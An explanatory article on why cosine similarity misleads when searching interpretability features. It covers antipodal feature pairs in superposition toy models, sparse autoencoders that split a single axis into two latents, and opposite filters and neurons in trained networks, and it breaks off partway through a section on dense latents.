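# Opposite-polarity feature pairs and the pitfalls of cosine similarity in feature search

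## What does cosine similarity say about two features?

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors (lists of numbers of equal length) point in the same direction. It ranges from +1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It is a basic tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and its uses in AI safety, which include monitoring models and comparing one model with another. Many of the objects that researchers search for, sort and match are vectors. Researchers usually use cosine similarity to decide which ones belong together, but this causes problems when the similarity is negative.

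### Features as directions

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. The main activation vector is the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model that Google DeepMind released in 2024, this vector has 2,304 entries, according to the technical report *Gemma 2* (2024). You can picture it as an arrow from the origin in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

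A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the activation vector as the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. The best-known early evidence for this model came from word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" lands near the vector for "queen".

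Comparing two features by cosine similarity requires each to have a single direction, and not every feature does. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The days of the week are a counterexample to the strong version, because in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B they lie on a circle, which leaves no single vector to compare. Whether a feature appears linear can also depend on how it is specified. In a model of the board game Othello, linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property from activations) distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones with 99%.

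A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles, but a language model plausibly has to represent far more than d properties of text. Elhage and colleagues explain this with superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with d. Because the directions overlap slightly, the features interfere, and an active feature looks like a faint version of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Sparse features, which are absent from most inputs, interfere less because they are seldom active together. In one demonstration, a tiny network had to fit five features into two dimensions. With dense features, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two antipodal pairs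 (pairs of vectors with cosine similarity near −1), and at 90% it kept all five in a pentagon. Opposite directions are therefore an ordinary product of superposition, at least in toy models, where two features that rarely occur together can share a line with little interference.

### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition makes features hard to find because their directions need not align with single coordinates of the activation vector. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a common tool for recovering them, is a separate, much simpler network that learns to reconstruct the language model's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, prefer this term because it distinguishes the learned entries from features the language model itself may contain. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues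 (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use "feature" for both, as does much of the older literature.

For an activation vector x, an SAE computes

fᵢ(x) = σ(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The first line, the encoder, takes the dot product of x with the latent's encoder vector eᵢ (the sum of the products of matching entries), adds a learned constant bᵢ, and applies an activation function σ. The result, fᵢ(x), is how strongly latent i fires. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each decoder vector dᵢ by its latent's firing strength, then adds these vectors and a constant vector c to give the reconstruction x̂. Training pushes x̂ towards x and penalises the latents' activity, so that only a few fire at once. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 latents fired on a token. One latent fires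 most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

The choice of σ matters whenever opposite directions are involved. The original choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. JumpReLU also zeroes values below a positive threshold learned separately for each latent, and TopK keeps only the K largest values. An SAE with any of these functions is a non-negative SAE, meaning its latents are never negative. This design is still in use. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies JumpReLU to the Qwen3 models.

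A latent in such an SAE can only add its decoder vector to the reconstruction, never subtract it. Suppose a latent's encoder and decoder vectors both equal the unit vector u, and bᵢ = 0. If the activation is 3u, the dot product is 3 and the latent contributes 3u, a perfect reconstruction. If the activation is −3u, the dot product is −3, ReLU returns zero, and the latent contributes nothing, even though the activation lies on the same line. The SAE needs another latent, with decoder vector −u, to cover that half of the line. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found many such pairs of latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

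### The scale from +1 to −1

The cosine similarity of two non-zero vectors u and w is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, w) = (u · w) / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. At +1 the angle is 0°, and the vectors have the same direction, whatever their lengths. At 0 the angle is 90°, and moving along one vector doesn't change the position along the other. At −1 the angle is 180°, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes as one vector being a negative multiple of the other. The angle doesn't change in proportion to the cosine. Vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are still about 18° apart, and those with a cosine of 0.5 are 60° apart.

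Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths, so multiplying either vector by a positive number doesn't change it. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (Kulkarni, 2026) illustrates this with two invented phrase vectors, (1, 0) for "cancer therapy" and (0.8, 0.6) for "tumor treatment". Their cosine is 0.8, and it stays 0.8 when the second vector is made five times as long. Multiplying one vector by a negative number changes the cosine's sign but not its size, so cos(u, −w) = −cos(u, w).

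A low cosine similarity can mean either that two vectors are nearly unrelated geometrically (a cosine near 0) or that they point in almost opposite directions (a cosine near −1). In the second case, each vector approximately determines the other, up to length. People often read cosine as a scale from "unrelated" to "identical", which suits document search by word counts because the entries are never negative and so the cosine can't fall below 0. Activation vectors and SAE weights have both positive and negative entries, so their cosines can be as low as −1.

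For vectors of length one, a nearest-neighbour search by straight-line distance produces the same ranking as one by cosine, so switching to distance does not help. Kulkarni shows that the squared distance between such vectors equals 2 − 2cos(u, w), which is 0 for identical vectors, 2 for orthogonal ones and 4 for opposite ones.

For SAEs, the cosine also depends on which vectors one compares, since every latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. Most comparisons use decoder vectors. Lieberum and colleagues keep theirs at length one during training, so the cosine equals the dot product. A high decoder cosine means that two latents write in similar directions. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that it does not test whether the latents fire on the same tokens or whether one has any causal effect on the other. Testing those requires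 activation data or interventions on the model. Likewise, a cosine near −1 shows that two latents write in opposite directions, but not what makes either of them fire.

### Directions and axes

Whether u and −u count as the same depends on whether the vector represents a direction or an axis. They are opposite directions, but they represent the same axis, because an axis is a line with no sign. Kulkarni illustrates a direction with a compass needle and an axis with a straight fibre that runs north–south. Reversing the needle changes the heading, but reversing an arrow drawn along the fibre doesn't change the fibre.

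Confusing axes with directions can make even an average misleading. Kulkarni takes six recorded orientations: 10°, 190°, 12°, 192°, 8° and 188°. As axes, they all lie within 2° of a line at 10°, but as directions they form three opposite pairs, so their average vector has length zero. If the six numbers were wind directions, zero would be the correct average, and reporting one shared orientation would hide the fact that the wind had reversed.

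These two readings correspond to two versions of cosine similarity. Signed cosine compares directions, while absolute cosine, |cos(u, w)|, ignores the sign and compares axes. Squaring the cosine gives the same ranking as taking its absolute value. Which version is appropriate depends on whether the sign of the vectors is meaningful. Principal component analysis, which finds the lines along which data vary most, returns vectors with an arbitrary sign, so only their axes are meaningful. The sign of a non-negative latent's decoder vector does matter, because the latent can push activations in only one direction along the line.

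### What chance produces

A cosine means little without a baseline for unrelated vectors. If we take two random unit vectors in d dimensions and rotate the space so that the first lies along the first coordinate axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states the general result that two random vectors in high dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, where d = 2,304, the standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.021, so roughly two thirds of random pairs are within 1.2° of a right angle.

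*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) shows that the angle θ between two random directions in d dimensions has a probability density proportional to (sin θ)ᵈ⁻². This density is symmetric around 90°, so a cosine of −0.95 is exactly as unlikely by chance as +0.95. In Gemma 2 2B, each is about 46 standard deviations from zero, and under this formula the probability that a random pair has a cosine this extreme is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

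The more pairs a dictionary contains, the more extreme the cosines that can occur by chance. The smaller Gemma Scope SAEs have 16,384 latents and so about 134 million pairs. Cai and colleagues also derived how the smallest and largest angles behave in a large random set. For a random dictionary of this size, their result puts the highest cosine near +0.12 and the lowest near −0.12, which is still far from the −1 of an antipodal pair.

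Learned vectors are not random draws, so the baseline can rule out coincidence but cannot explain what produced a large cosine. It also shows that a value near 0 proves little. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which earlier work had reported that concepts which can vary independently have orthogonal vectors. This became less convincing once others observed that random concepts are nearly orthogonal too. The baseline also does not show how geometry relates to meaning. Contrastive concepts, which people regard as opposites, such as hot and cold, may have a cosine far from −1, partly because they have so much in common.

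### Three vectors and two rankings

The central problem appears even in two dimensions. Suppose someone uses the feature u = (1, 0) to search a dictionary that contains an exact copy of u, the orthogonal vector v = (0, 1), and the opposite vector −u = (−1, 0).

| Vector in the dictionary | Signed cosine with u | Absolute cosine with u |
|---|---|---|
| u, a duplicate | +1 | 1 |
| v, unrelated | 0 | 0 |
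| −u, the opposite | −1 | 1 |

Sorting by signed cosine puts −u at the bottom, below a vector unrelated to u. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the latent opposite the query would rank below thousands of irrelevant ones, even though it shares the query's axis. Sorting by absolute cosine brings −u to the top, but ties it with the duplicate of u. The signed values distinguish the duplicate, the unrelated vector and −u, but people lose this information if they read only the top of the list or drop the sign.

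Neuronpedia, a website that offers search over 50 million latents and other vectors, lists the top features by cosine similarity on its latent pages. *Resurrecting the Salmon*, a 2025 study of domain-specific SAEs, uses cosine similarity to match latents between SAEs. In either setting, a signed ranking misses the antipodal partner. For monitoring, the danger is ignoring the sign. In one case in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a latent matched a feature's axis with an absolute cosine of 0.9997 but pointed the opposite way, and it never fired when the feature was present.

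## When does a network place two features in opposite directions?

The usual explanation for antipodal pairs comes from Elhage and colleagues' toy models, which are small enough to work through by hand. It depends on how often the two features are active together and on a function, such as ReLU, that sets negative values to zero when the network reads the features. Trained image and language models also contain opposite vectors, though the evidence for these is patchier.

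### The toy model

The toy model takes a list x of n feature values, compresses it into a shorter list h of m numbers, and then tries to rebuild x:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is one feature's direction in the compressed space. The second line takes the dot product of h with each feature's direction, adds a learned constant bᵢ, and sets negative results to zero. Elhage and colleagues generated the feature values themselves, so they knew what the network had to store. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂, weighted by each feature's importance.

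Suppose only feature j is active, with value xⱼ. The output for any other feature i should be zero, but it is ReLU((Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ). With bᵢ = 0, a positive dot product produces a false signal, but ReLU turns the result of any negative dot product into zero, the correct output. Opposite directions are therefore no worse than orthogonal ones in this case. Elhage and colleagues describe this negative interference as "free" when only one feature is active. When both are active, it does harm because each subtracts from the other's signal, but this happens less often when features are sparser.

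Without the ReLU, the sign of the interference gives no such advantage. The loss of the linear version contains a penalty of (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² for each ordered pair of features, so a dot product of −1 adds as much loss as one of +1. In that simplified loss, storing two features in one dimension as +1 and −1 adds 2, whereas leaving one out adds 1. A linear model therefore never lowers its loss by storing more features than it has dimensions.

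### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one dimension, so h is a single number. Each feature is active with probability p, and when active its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For now, b is zero.

One option is W = (1, 0), which stores the first feature and drops the second. The second output is then always zero, so its squared error is x₂². The square of a uniform value averages 1/3, and the feature is active with probability p, so the expected squared error is p/3.

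The other option is the antipodal pair, W = (1, −1). Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0, then h = 0.7 and the outputs are 0.7 and 0. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.7, then h = −0.7 and the outputs are 0 and 0.7. Both results are correct. But if x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, then h = 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Each output is too low by 0.2, the smaller of the two input values.

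When both features are active, the total squared error is twice the square of the smaller value. If the two values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the square of the smaller one averages 1/6, so the total squared error averages 1/3. The pair's expected squared error is therefore one third of the probability that both features are active.

| How the two features occur | Probability that both are active | Cost of the pair | Cost at p = 0.05 |
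|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independently | p² | p²/3 | 0.0008 |
| Always together | p | p/3 | 0.0167 |

Dropping one feature gives a loss of 0.0167 at p = 0.05 in every row. Placing the two features in opposite directions reduces that loss by a factor of 20 if they are independent, and to zero if they never co-occur. If they always co-occur, it doesn't reduce the loss at all.

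*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) names two kinds of error. Alternating interference arises when one feature is active and the network has to avoid registering the other as active, and it grows in proportion to p. Simultaneous interference arises when both are active, and for independent features it grows with p². An antipodal pair read through a ReLU has no alternating interference, so its error falls quickly as features become rarer.

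If the network can learn b, it can set the output of a dropped feature to that feature's average value, p/2, which lowers the loss from dropping it to p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.05 this is 0.0160, so the comparison hardly changes. But for features that always co-occur, dropping one is now slightly better than pairing them in opposite directions. Giving both the same direction, W = (1, 1)/√2, is better still, because each output is then the average of the two values and the loss is only p/12.

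The distribution of feature values also matters. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider features that are 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Dropping one of two features gives a loss of p, while placing them in opposite directions gives a loss of 2p², so the opposite pair gives a lower loss only when p is below 1/2.

Features of unequal importance must be sparser for pairing to be worthwhile. If the second feature has importance I, below 1, then dropping it adds Ip/3 to the loss. Pairing two independent features adds (1 + I)p²/6, because the more important feature is also reconstructed less accurately when both are active. Pairing therefore gives a lower loss only if p < 2I/(1 + I). If one feature is a tenth as important as the other, p must be below about 18%. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each point of a grid of sparsities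 and importances, and saw the solution switch abruptly between dropping a feature and pairing it. They compare this to a phase change in physics, such as ice melting.

### Half a dimension for each feature

With more features and dimensions, Elhage and colleagues needed a way to measure how much space each feature has to itself. They defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

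where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The denominator counts how many features share the line through Wᵢ. A feature orthogonal to all others scores 1. For two unit vectors in an antipodal pair that are orthogonal to everything else, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so each scores 1/2.

The formula squares the dot products, so it discards their sign, as absolute cosine does. Two features with the same direction would score 1/2 each, like an antipodal pair. Telling the two cases apart requires the sign of Wᵢ · Wⱼ.

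In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that each learned feature took up about half a dimension on average over a wide range of sparsities. They also found antipodal pairs among the feature directions. Half a dimension per feature is the least space that allows features to avoid positive interference. In m dimensions, at most 2m nonzero vectors can avoid having a positive dot product with one another, and the only way to reach 2m is with m antipodal pairs on perpendicular axes.

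Beyond two features per dimension, some positive interference is unavoidable. In a pentagon of five features in two dimensions, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a cosine of about 0.31. The network can remove small false signals by making b slightly negative, but this also reduces the true signals. As features become even sparser, this trade-off becomes worthwhile, and the network replaces pairs with pentagons and more crowded shapes. The most extreme case tested in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* had 160 features in 20 dimensions and 99% sparsity. In that case, each feature overlapped slightly with very many others instead of sharing a line with one partner.

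### Features that occur together or apart

The features in the larger networks discussed so far were independent, but features of real text and images are not. Elhage and colleagues tested how dependence affects the arrangement of four features, grouped into two sets of two, in two dimensions. When the two features in each set were never active together, training placed them in opposite directions. When they were always active together, training placed them at right angles, and each feature ended up opposite one from the other set.

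Six features in three co-occurring sets can't all be at right angles in two dimensions, and here the members of each set ended up side by side. When the features were active on more than about a quarter of inputs, each set merged into one direction that represented the sum of its members. This fits the worked example, where features that always co-occur have a loss of p/12 if they share a direction and four times that if they form an antipodal pair.

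In a real network, features that never occur together should be the most likely to point in opposite directions, and features that usually occur together the least likely. Features that never occur together could have opposite meanings, but they could also be two unrelated topics that never appear in the same sentence.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that even a ReLU network with too few dimensions may not form pairs. They trained autoencoders of the same kind on 12 features with a cyclic pattern of correlations, like that of the months in text, where January appears more often with December and February than with August. The result depended on the number of dimensions:

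- With fewer than 6 dimensions, the features lay on a circle, in the order of the cycle.
- With 6 to 10 dimensions, they formed antipodal pairs.
- With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own.

Six is also the smallest number of dimensions that can hold 12 features as opposite pairs, with each pair perpendicular to the others. With fewer dimensions, the network could not avoid positive interference, but the circular arrangement made it useful. If January and February tend to occur together, a signal from January that leaks into the output for February is often correct. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. In a circle of 12 evenly spaced directions, each feature has an opposite 180° away, but it also has neighbours 30° away on both sides, so the neighbours have components along the line through that opposite pair.

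They found the same effect with real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words each Wikipedia passage contained, and trained autoencoders to compress these lists. Related words clustered together, and "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles". The ReLU still helped by suppressing the output for "Beatles" when similar words appeared without it.

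Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, strengthens the tendency of correlated features to share directions. Antipodal pairs give each of d features a direction of length one, so their squared weights add up to about d. If the features are correlated enough for m dimensions to capture most of their variation, the network can use shared directions whose squared weights add up to only m. When Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, clusters that had weakened in wider autoencoders came back. They don't fully explain when each arrangement occurs, and their data consist of word lists without word order.

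### How often a pair emerges

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) measured how often training places two features, A and B, in opposite directions. They trained 1,200 small autoencoders with different sparsities and widths. They also varied a gate that reduced co-occurrence. Whenever A and B were both active, the gate had a set probability of removing one of them, chosen at random. They counted a run as antipodal if the cosine between the two encoder directions ended below −0.9.

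| Probability that the gate removes one feature | Antipodal runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 of 240 | 5.4% |
| 0.25 | 61 of 240 | 25.4% |
| 0.5 | 76 of 240 | 31.7% |
| 0.75 | 89 of 240 | 37.1% |
| 1 | 116 of 240 | 48.3% |

Chance alone would produce some of these opposite pairs. The autoencoders had 2, 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, and in two dimensions a pair of random directions has a 14% chance of a cosine below −0.9. Averaged over the four widths, the chance is about 4%, or 10 runs in 240. The 116 runs at full strength are far above this. The 13 runs without the gate are barely above it, which is unsurprising because A could pair with any other feature just as well as with B.

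The gate reduced co-occurrence by removing features, which also made them rarer. If A and B were each active half the time before the gate, each was active only 37.5% of the time with the gate at full strength. For features active 1% of the time, the reduction is negligible. Since rarity also favours pairs in the toy model, part of the increase may come from rarity rather than mutual exclusion. Even when A and B never occurred together, fewer than half of the runs placed them in opposite directions.

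### Opposite filters and neurons in trained networks

Evidence from networks trained on real tasks predates the toy model. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its first layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds according to its dot product with the patch beneath it. For every filter, Shang and colleagues found the filter with the lowest cosine similarity to it. In the first layer, these partners were often nearly exact opposites, so one filter was light where the other was dark.

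The lowest of many cosines tends to be negative even by chance, so the same search was run on random filters for comparison. The lowest cosines in the first layer were much more negative than those from the random filters. The difference shrank with each deeper layer and was small by the fifth.

Their explanation resembles the toy model but starts from one quantity instead of two features. A filter's response can be positive or negative, and both signs carry information about the image. ReLU discards the negative half, so the network has to learn a second filter, pointing the opposite way, to keep it. The two halves are mutually exclusive because they can never be active at the same place. The same limitation can lead an SAE to split one axis into two latents.

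Shang and colleagues tested this by replacing ReLU with a function they called concatenated ReLU, which outputs both ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) for each response z. In a network with this function in its first four layers, the opposite filters disappeared, and the lowest cosines matched those of random filters. This is strong evidence that ReLU causes the pairing, although the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the second network's architecture also differed from AlexNet's. A version that used concatenated ReLU in three layers, with half as many filters in each, had fewer parameters than the original and misclassified 40.5% of ImageNet images, compared with 41.8% for the original.

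The clearest example in language models is a pair of neurons in GPT-2 medium. Each neuron reads the residual stream through an input vector and writes to it through an output vector. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found one in the last layer with unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on which token the model predicted. When they increased its activation, the model's final normalisation step scaled everything else down, which made the model less certain without much changing the order of the candidate tokens. They called it an entropy neuron, after the standard measure of uncertainty.

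A neuron one layer earlier had an output vector with a cosine of −0.886 to that of the entropy neuron, and forcing its activation higher made the model more certain. That cosine is about 28 standard deviations from zero, relative to random vectors in GPT-2 medium's 1,024 dimensions. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, is a smooth relative of ReLU that never goes below about −0.17, so one neuron can push strongly in only one direction. A second neuron is therefore useful for adjusting the model's confidence in the other direction.

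Gurnee and colleagues found an even more extreme pair in GPT-2 small. But they found these neurons by investigating unusual weights, so the examples do not show how common such pairs are. The mechanism may also be more complicated than it looks, since increasing the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the model's uncertainty.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a different kind of opposition, within single neurons. Almost all neurons that activated very frequently had input and output vectors that pointed in nearly opposite directions. Such a neuron reads a direction and then writes against it, which would tend to weaken what it detects. They list this among the results they don't fully understand. A negative cosine between an input vector and an output vector therefore doesn't necessarily indicate two opposed features.

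### From toy models to language models

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their results. Several of the conditions that let the toy model place two features in opposite directions with little added error hold only partly in a language model.

When only one of two opposite features is active, a ReLU on each output removes the negative interference with the other. In a language model, the neurons apply a similar function to what they read, but attention heads, which move information between tokens, first read the residual stream through linear maps, which pass negative interference on at full strength. For two features stored in one dimension, Shi and colleagues report that any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained, while a ReLU readout approaches perfect recovery as the features become sparser.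 How much two opposite features interfere in a language model therefore depends on which components read them.

A network may also have too many features to put them all in perpendicular antipodal pairs. The 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream could hold at most 4,608 features in such pairs, while even the smaller Gemma Scope SAEs have 16,384 latents. Latents don't correspond one to one with features, but even if only half of them represent distinct features, more than 40% of those features would not fit. Some pairs could still exist among many other overlapping directions, as the neurons in GPT-2 suggest. A large network also has many nearly orthogonal directions available, so it has less need to put two features on one line than the one-dimensional example implies.

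The training objective also differs. The toy model is trained to reproduce every feature's value, and its loss counts each error separately. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so an error in a feature matters only as far as it changes that prediction. Two features that are often active together might still share an axis if the prediction depends only on the difference between them.

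None of this rules out antipodal pairs in large models, where many features are sparse and many exclude each other. But the toy model doesn't show how common they are there. To count them, researchers need to know the features' directions. These are the columns of W in the toy model, but in a language model researchers have to estimate them, often with SAEs, which can create opposite pairs that aren't in the model.

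## When does a sparse autoencoder split one axis into two latents?

A non-negative SAE can learn an antipodal pair of latents even when the network stores a single quantity on one axis. Whether it does depends on how often the quantity takes each value. Dorrell (2026) solved the simplest case exactly in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, and Sun and colleagues measured how strongly latents pair up in SAEs trained on language models.

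### What one latent can cover

A non-negative latent can add its decoder vector but not subtract it, so it can move the reconstruction away from the SAE's constant vector c in only one direction. A better encoder would not help, because the encoder only sets the firing strength, and reaching the other side of c would require a negative strength.

Suppose a quantity varies between −3 and +3 along the unit vector u. With c at zero, covering that range takes two latents, one for u and one for −u. If c moves to −3u, every value lies on the same side of c, so a single latent with decoder vector u can cover the range by firing with a strength between 0 and 6. But a value of 0, which needed no activity before, now needs a firing strength of 3. Since training penalises activity, one latent for the whole axis can incur a larger penalty than two latents that each cover half of it.

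### Why the median matters

Dorrell studied a loss that adds the squared reconstruction error to an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total firing strength:

loss = average of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ Σᵢ fᵢ )

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on activity. All decoder vectors have length one, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the decoder vectors longer and the firing strengths smaller. To get an exact solution, Dorrell considered rank-one data, which vary along a single line, so each data point is a single number.

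If λ is very small, the SAE reconstructs the data almost perfectly, and the penalty only affects which way of doing so it learns. A latent that points up the line must fire with strength x − c to reach a value x above c, and one that points down must fire with strength c − x to reach a value x below c. Both strengths equal the distance between x and c, so the penalty is proportional to the mean distance between the data and c.

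The median minimises this mean distance. Raising c slightly brings it closer to every value above it and further from every value below it, so the mean distance falls as long as more than half of the values lie above c. A single latent can only represent values on one side of c, so c must be at one end of the data, whereas two latents allow c to be at the median. The second latent therefore lowers the penalty unless the median is already at one end, which happens when at least half of the values equal the minimum or at least half equal the maximum.

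Suppose a variable is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and c is the value at which no latent is active. With one latent, c must be at an end of the range, say 0, and the mean activity is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5. With two latents, c can be 1, which lowers the mean activity to (1 + 0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.0. If a variable is instead 0 in 70% of cases and positive otherwise, its median is 0, so one latent is enough. Raising c from 0 to 0.1 would increase the mean activity by 0.07 because of the zeros, and the other values would lower it by at most 0.03.

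Dorrell proves the same result in two ways. The first proof derives the threshold from the conditions that any optimal solution must satisfy. Later in the paper, Dorrell drops the limit on the number of latents and finds that, as λ goes to zero, the best c is the geometric median, the point with the smallest mean distance to the data. On a line, this is the ordinary median.

The same threshold holds when λ is small but not zero. Let q be the share of data points at the minimum, and suppose that a single latent points up and c sits a distance δ above the minimum. The points at the minimum are then wrong by δ, which adds qδ² to the loss. All other points are closer to c by δ, which lowers the loss by 2λ(1 − q)δ. The total is smallest at δ = λ(1 − q)/q. As a second latent, pointing down, becomes active, it lowers the squared error at an initial rate of 2δ but raises the penalty at a rate of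 2λ. It therefore reduces the loss only if δ is larger than λ, which requires q to be below 1/2. With λ = 0.1, the single latent leaves an error of 0.04 at the minimum if the variable is there 70% of the time, and 0.3 if it is there 25% of the time.

Dorrell found that two latents always suffice for rank-one data, even when the data include a small cluster of very high values. A latent on a line can point in only two directions, and splitting activity among several latents that point the same way doesn't change the total. When Dorrell let ten latents encode a single variable, only two became active. An ordinary ReLU encoder can also compute this solution, with one latent firing above an upper threshold and the other below a lower one, so the result holds for standard SAEs as well as idealised ones.

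### Sparse variables with two signs

In Dorrell's summary, a variable active less than half the time gets one latent, and a denser one gets an antipodal pair. "Active" here means different from the variable's minimum value. For variables that are never negative, this is the same as being nonzero, but a variable that is usually zero and sometimes positive or negative counts as active most of the time.

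| Variable | Mean activity with one latent | Mean activity with two |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 or 3, equally likely | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 in 40% of cases; 1, 2 or 3 in 20% each | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0 in 70% of cases, 1 in 30% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 in 70% of cases; −1 or +1 in 15% each | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The last two variables are zero equally often, but the last one is at its minimum in only 15% of cases, and its median is in the middle of its range. To represent it with one latent, the SAE would have to set c to −1 and fire the latent on 85% of inputs, including all the zeros. If c stayed at 0, the latent would miss every −1, which is half of the variation. The variable therefore needs two latents however sparse it is, as long as both signs occur and the SAE has spare latents.

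The data in the last row could also come from two separate features that never occur together, lie in opposite directions and are each present 15% of the time. Training produced this arrangement in the toy models. The SAE receives only the activations, which are the same in both cases, so it returns the same two latents. Finding the pair therefore does not show whether the network has one variable with two signs or two features that share an axis.

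The first row shows the reverse case, in which a variable with no negative values still gets a pair of latents. The same could happen to a quantity such as a token's distance from the start of a text. One latent would fire on late tokens and the other on early ones, with the division near the median distance in the training data. An SAE trained on longer texts could put the division elsewhere, even if the network had not changed.

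### Several axes and other penalties

A language model's activations vary along many lines at once. Dorrell extends the analysis by counting rays, which are half-lines that start at c. With enough latents and a very small penalty, the best dictionary needs one latent for each ray that contains data. A line with c in the middle has two rays, and a cross has four. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on cross-shaped data, only four became active, forming two antipodal pairs.

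Data form a cross only if at most one of the two variables is nonzero on each token. If two dense variables both vary on every token, the data spread across a plane in every direction. The optimal solution would then use more latents as the dictionary grew, and the geometry would not favor any two axes. The one-dimensional result explains why an SAE might split an isolated axis, but not which axes its latents will align with when several dense quantities vary together.

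The threshold of one half also depends on the L1 penalty. JumpReLU SAEs such as those in Gemma Scope are instead penalised for the number of latents that fire, and TopK SAEs fix that number in advance. If every firing adds the same penalty whatever its strength, distance from c no longer matters, and the best c is the most common value. For the first variable in the table, using one latent or two then gives the same penalty, because a latent fires on 75% of inputs either way. The second variable's most common value is its minimum, so one latent is enough, although two would give a lower L1 penalty.

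A pair still has an advantage under these rules when the values cluster around the middle of their range, as in a bell curve. If c is in the middle, neither latent has to fire for the many values close to c, and the resulting error is small. A single latent that covers the whole range would have to fire on almost every token. Many dense variables should therefore end up with two latents in all these designs, but the exact threshold applies only to the L1 penalty.

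Dorrell's approach also assumes that training finds an optimum, and one test gives some support for this. Any optimal dictionary must satisfy a condition that links the cosine between two decoder vectors to the inputs on which each latent fires. In an SAE for GPT-2 small, Dorrell found no violations among about 14 million ordered pairs of frequently active latents on the kind of text used in training. The condition is easy to satisfy, though, because a single suitable token can be enough.

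### Dense latents in trained SAEs

In trained SAEs, opposite pairs are most conspicuous among the dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Stolfo, Wu and Sachan (2025), in *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, reported that these latents typically emerge as nearly antipodal pairs that together reconstruct particular directions in the residual stream. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i an antipodality score:

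sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

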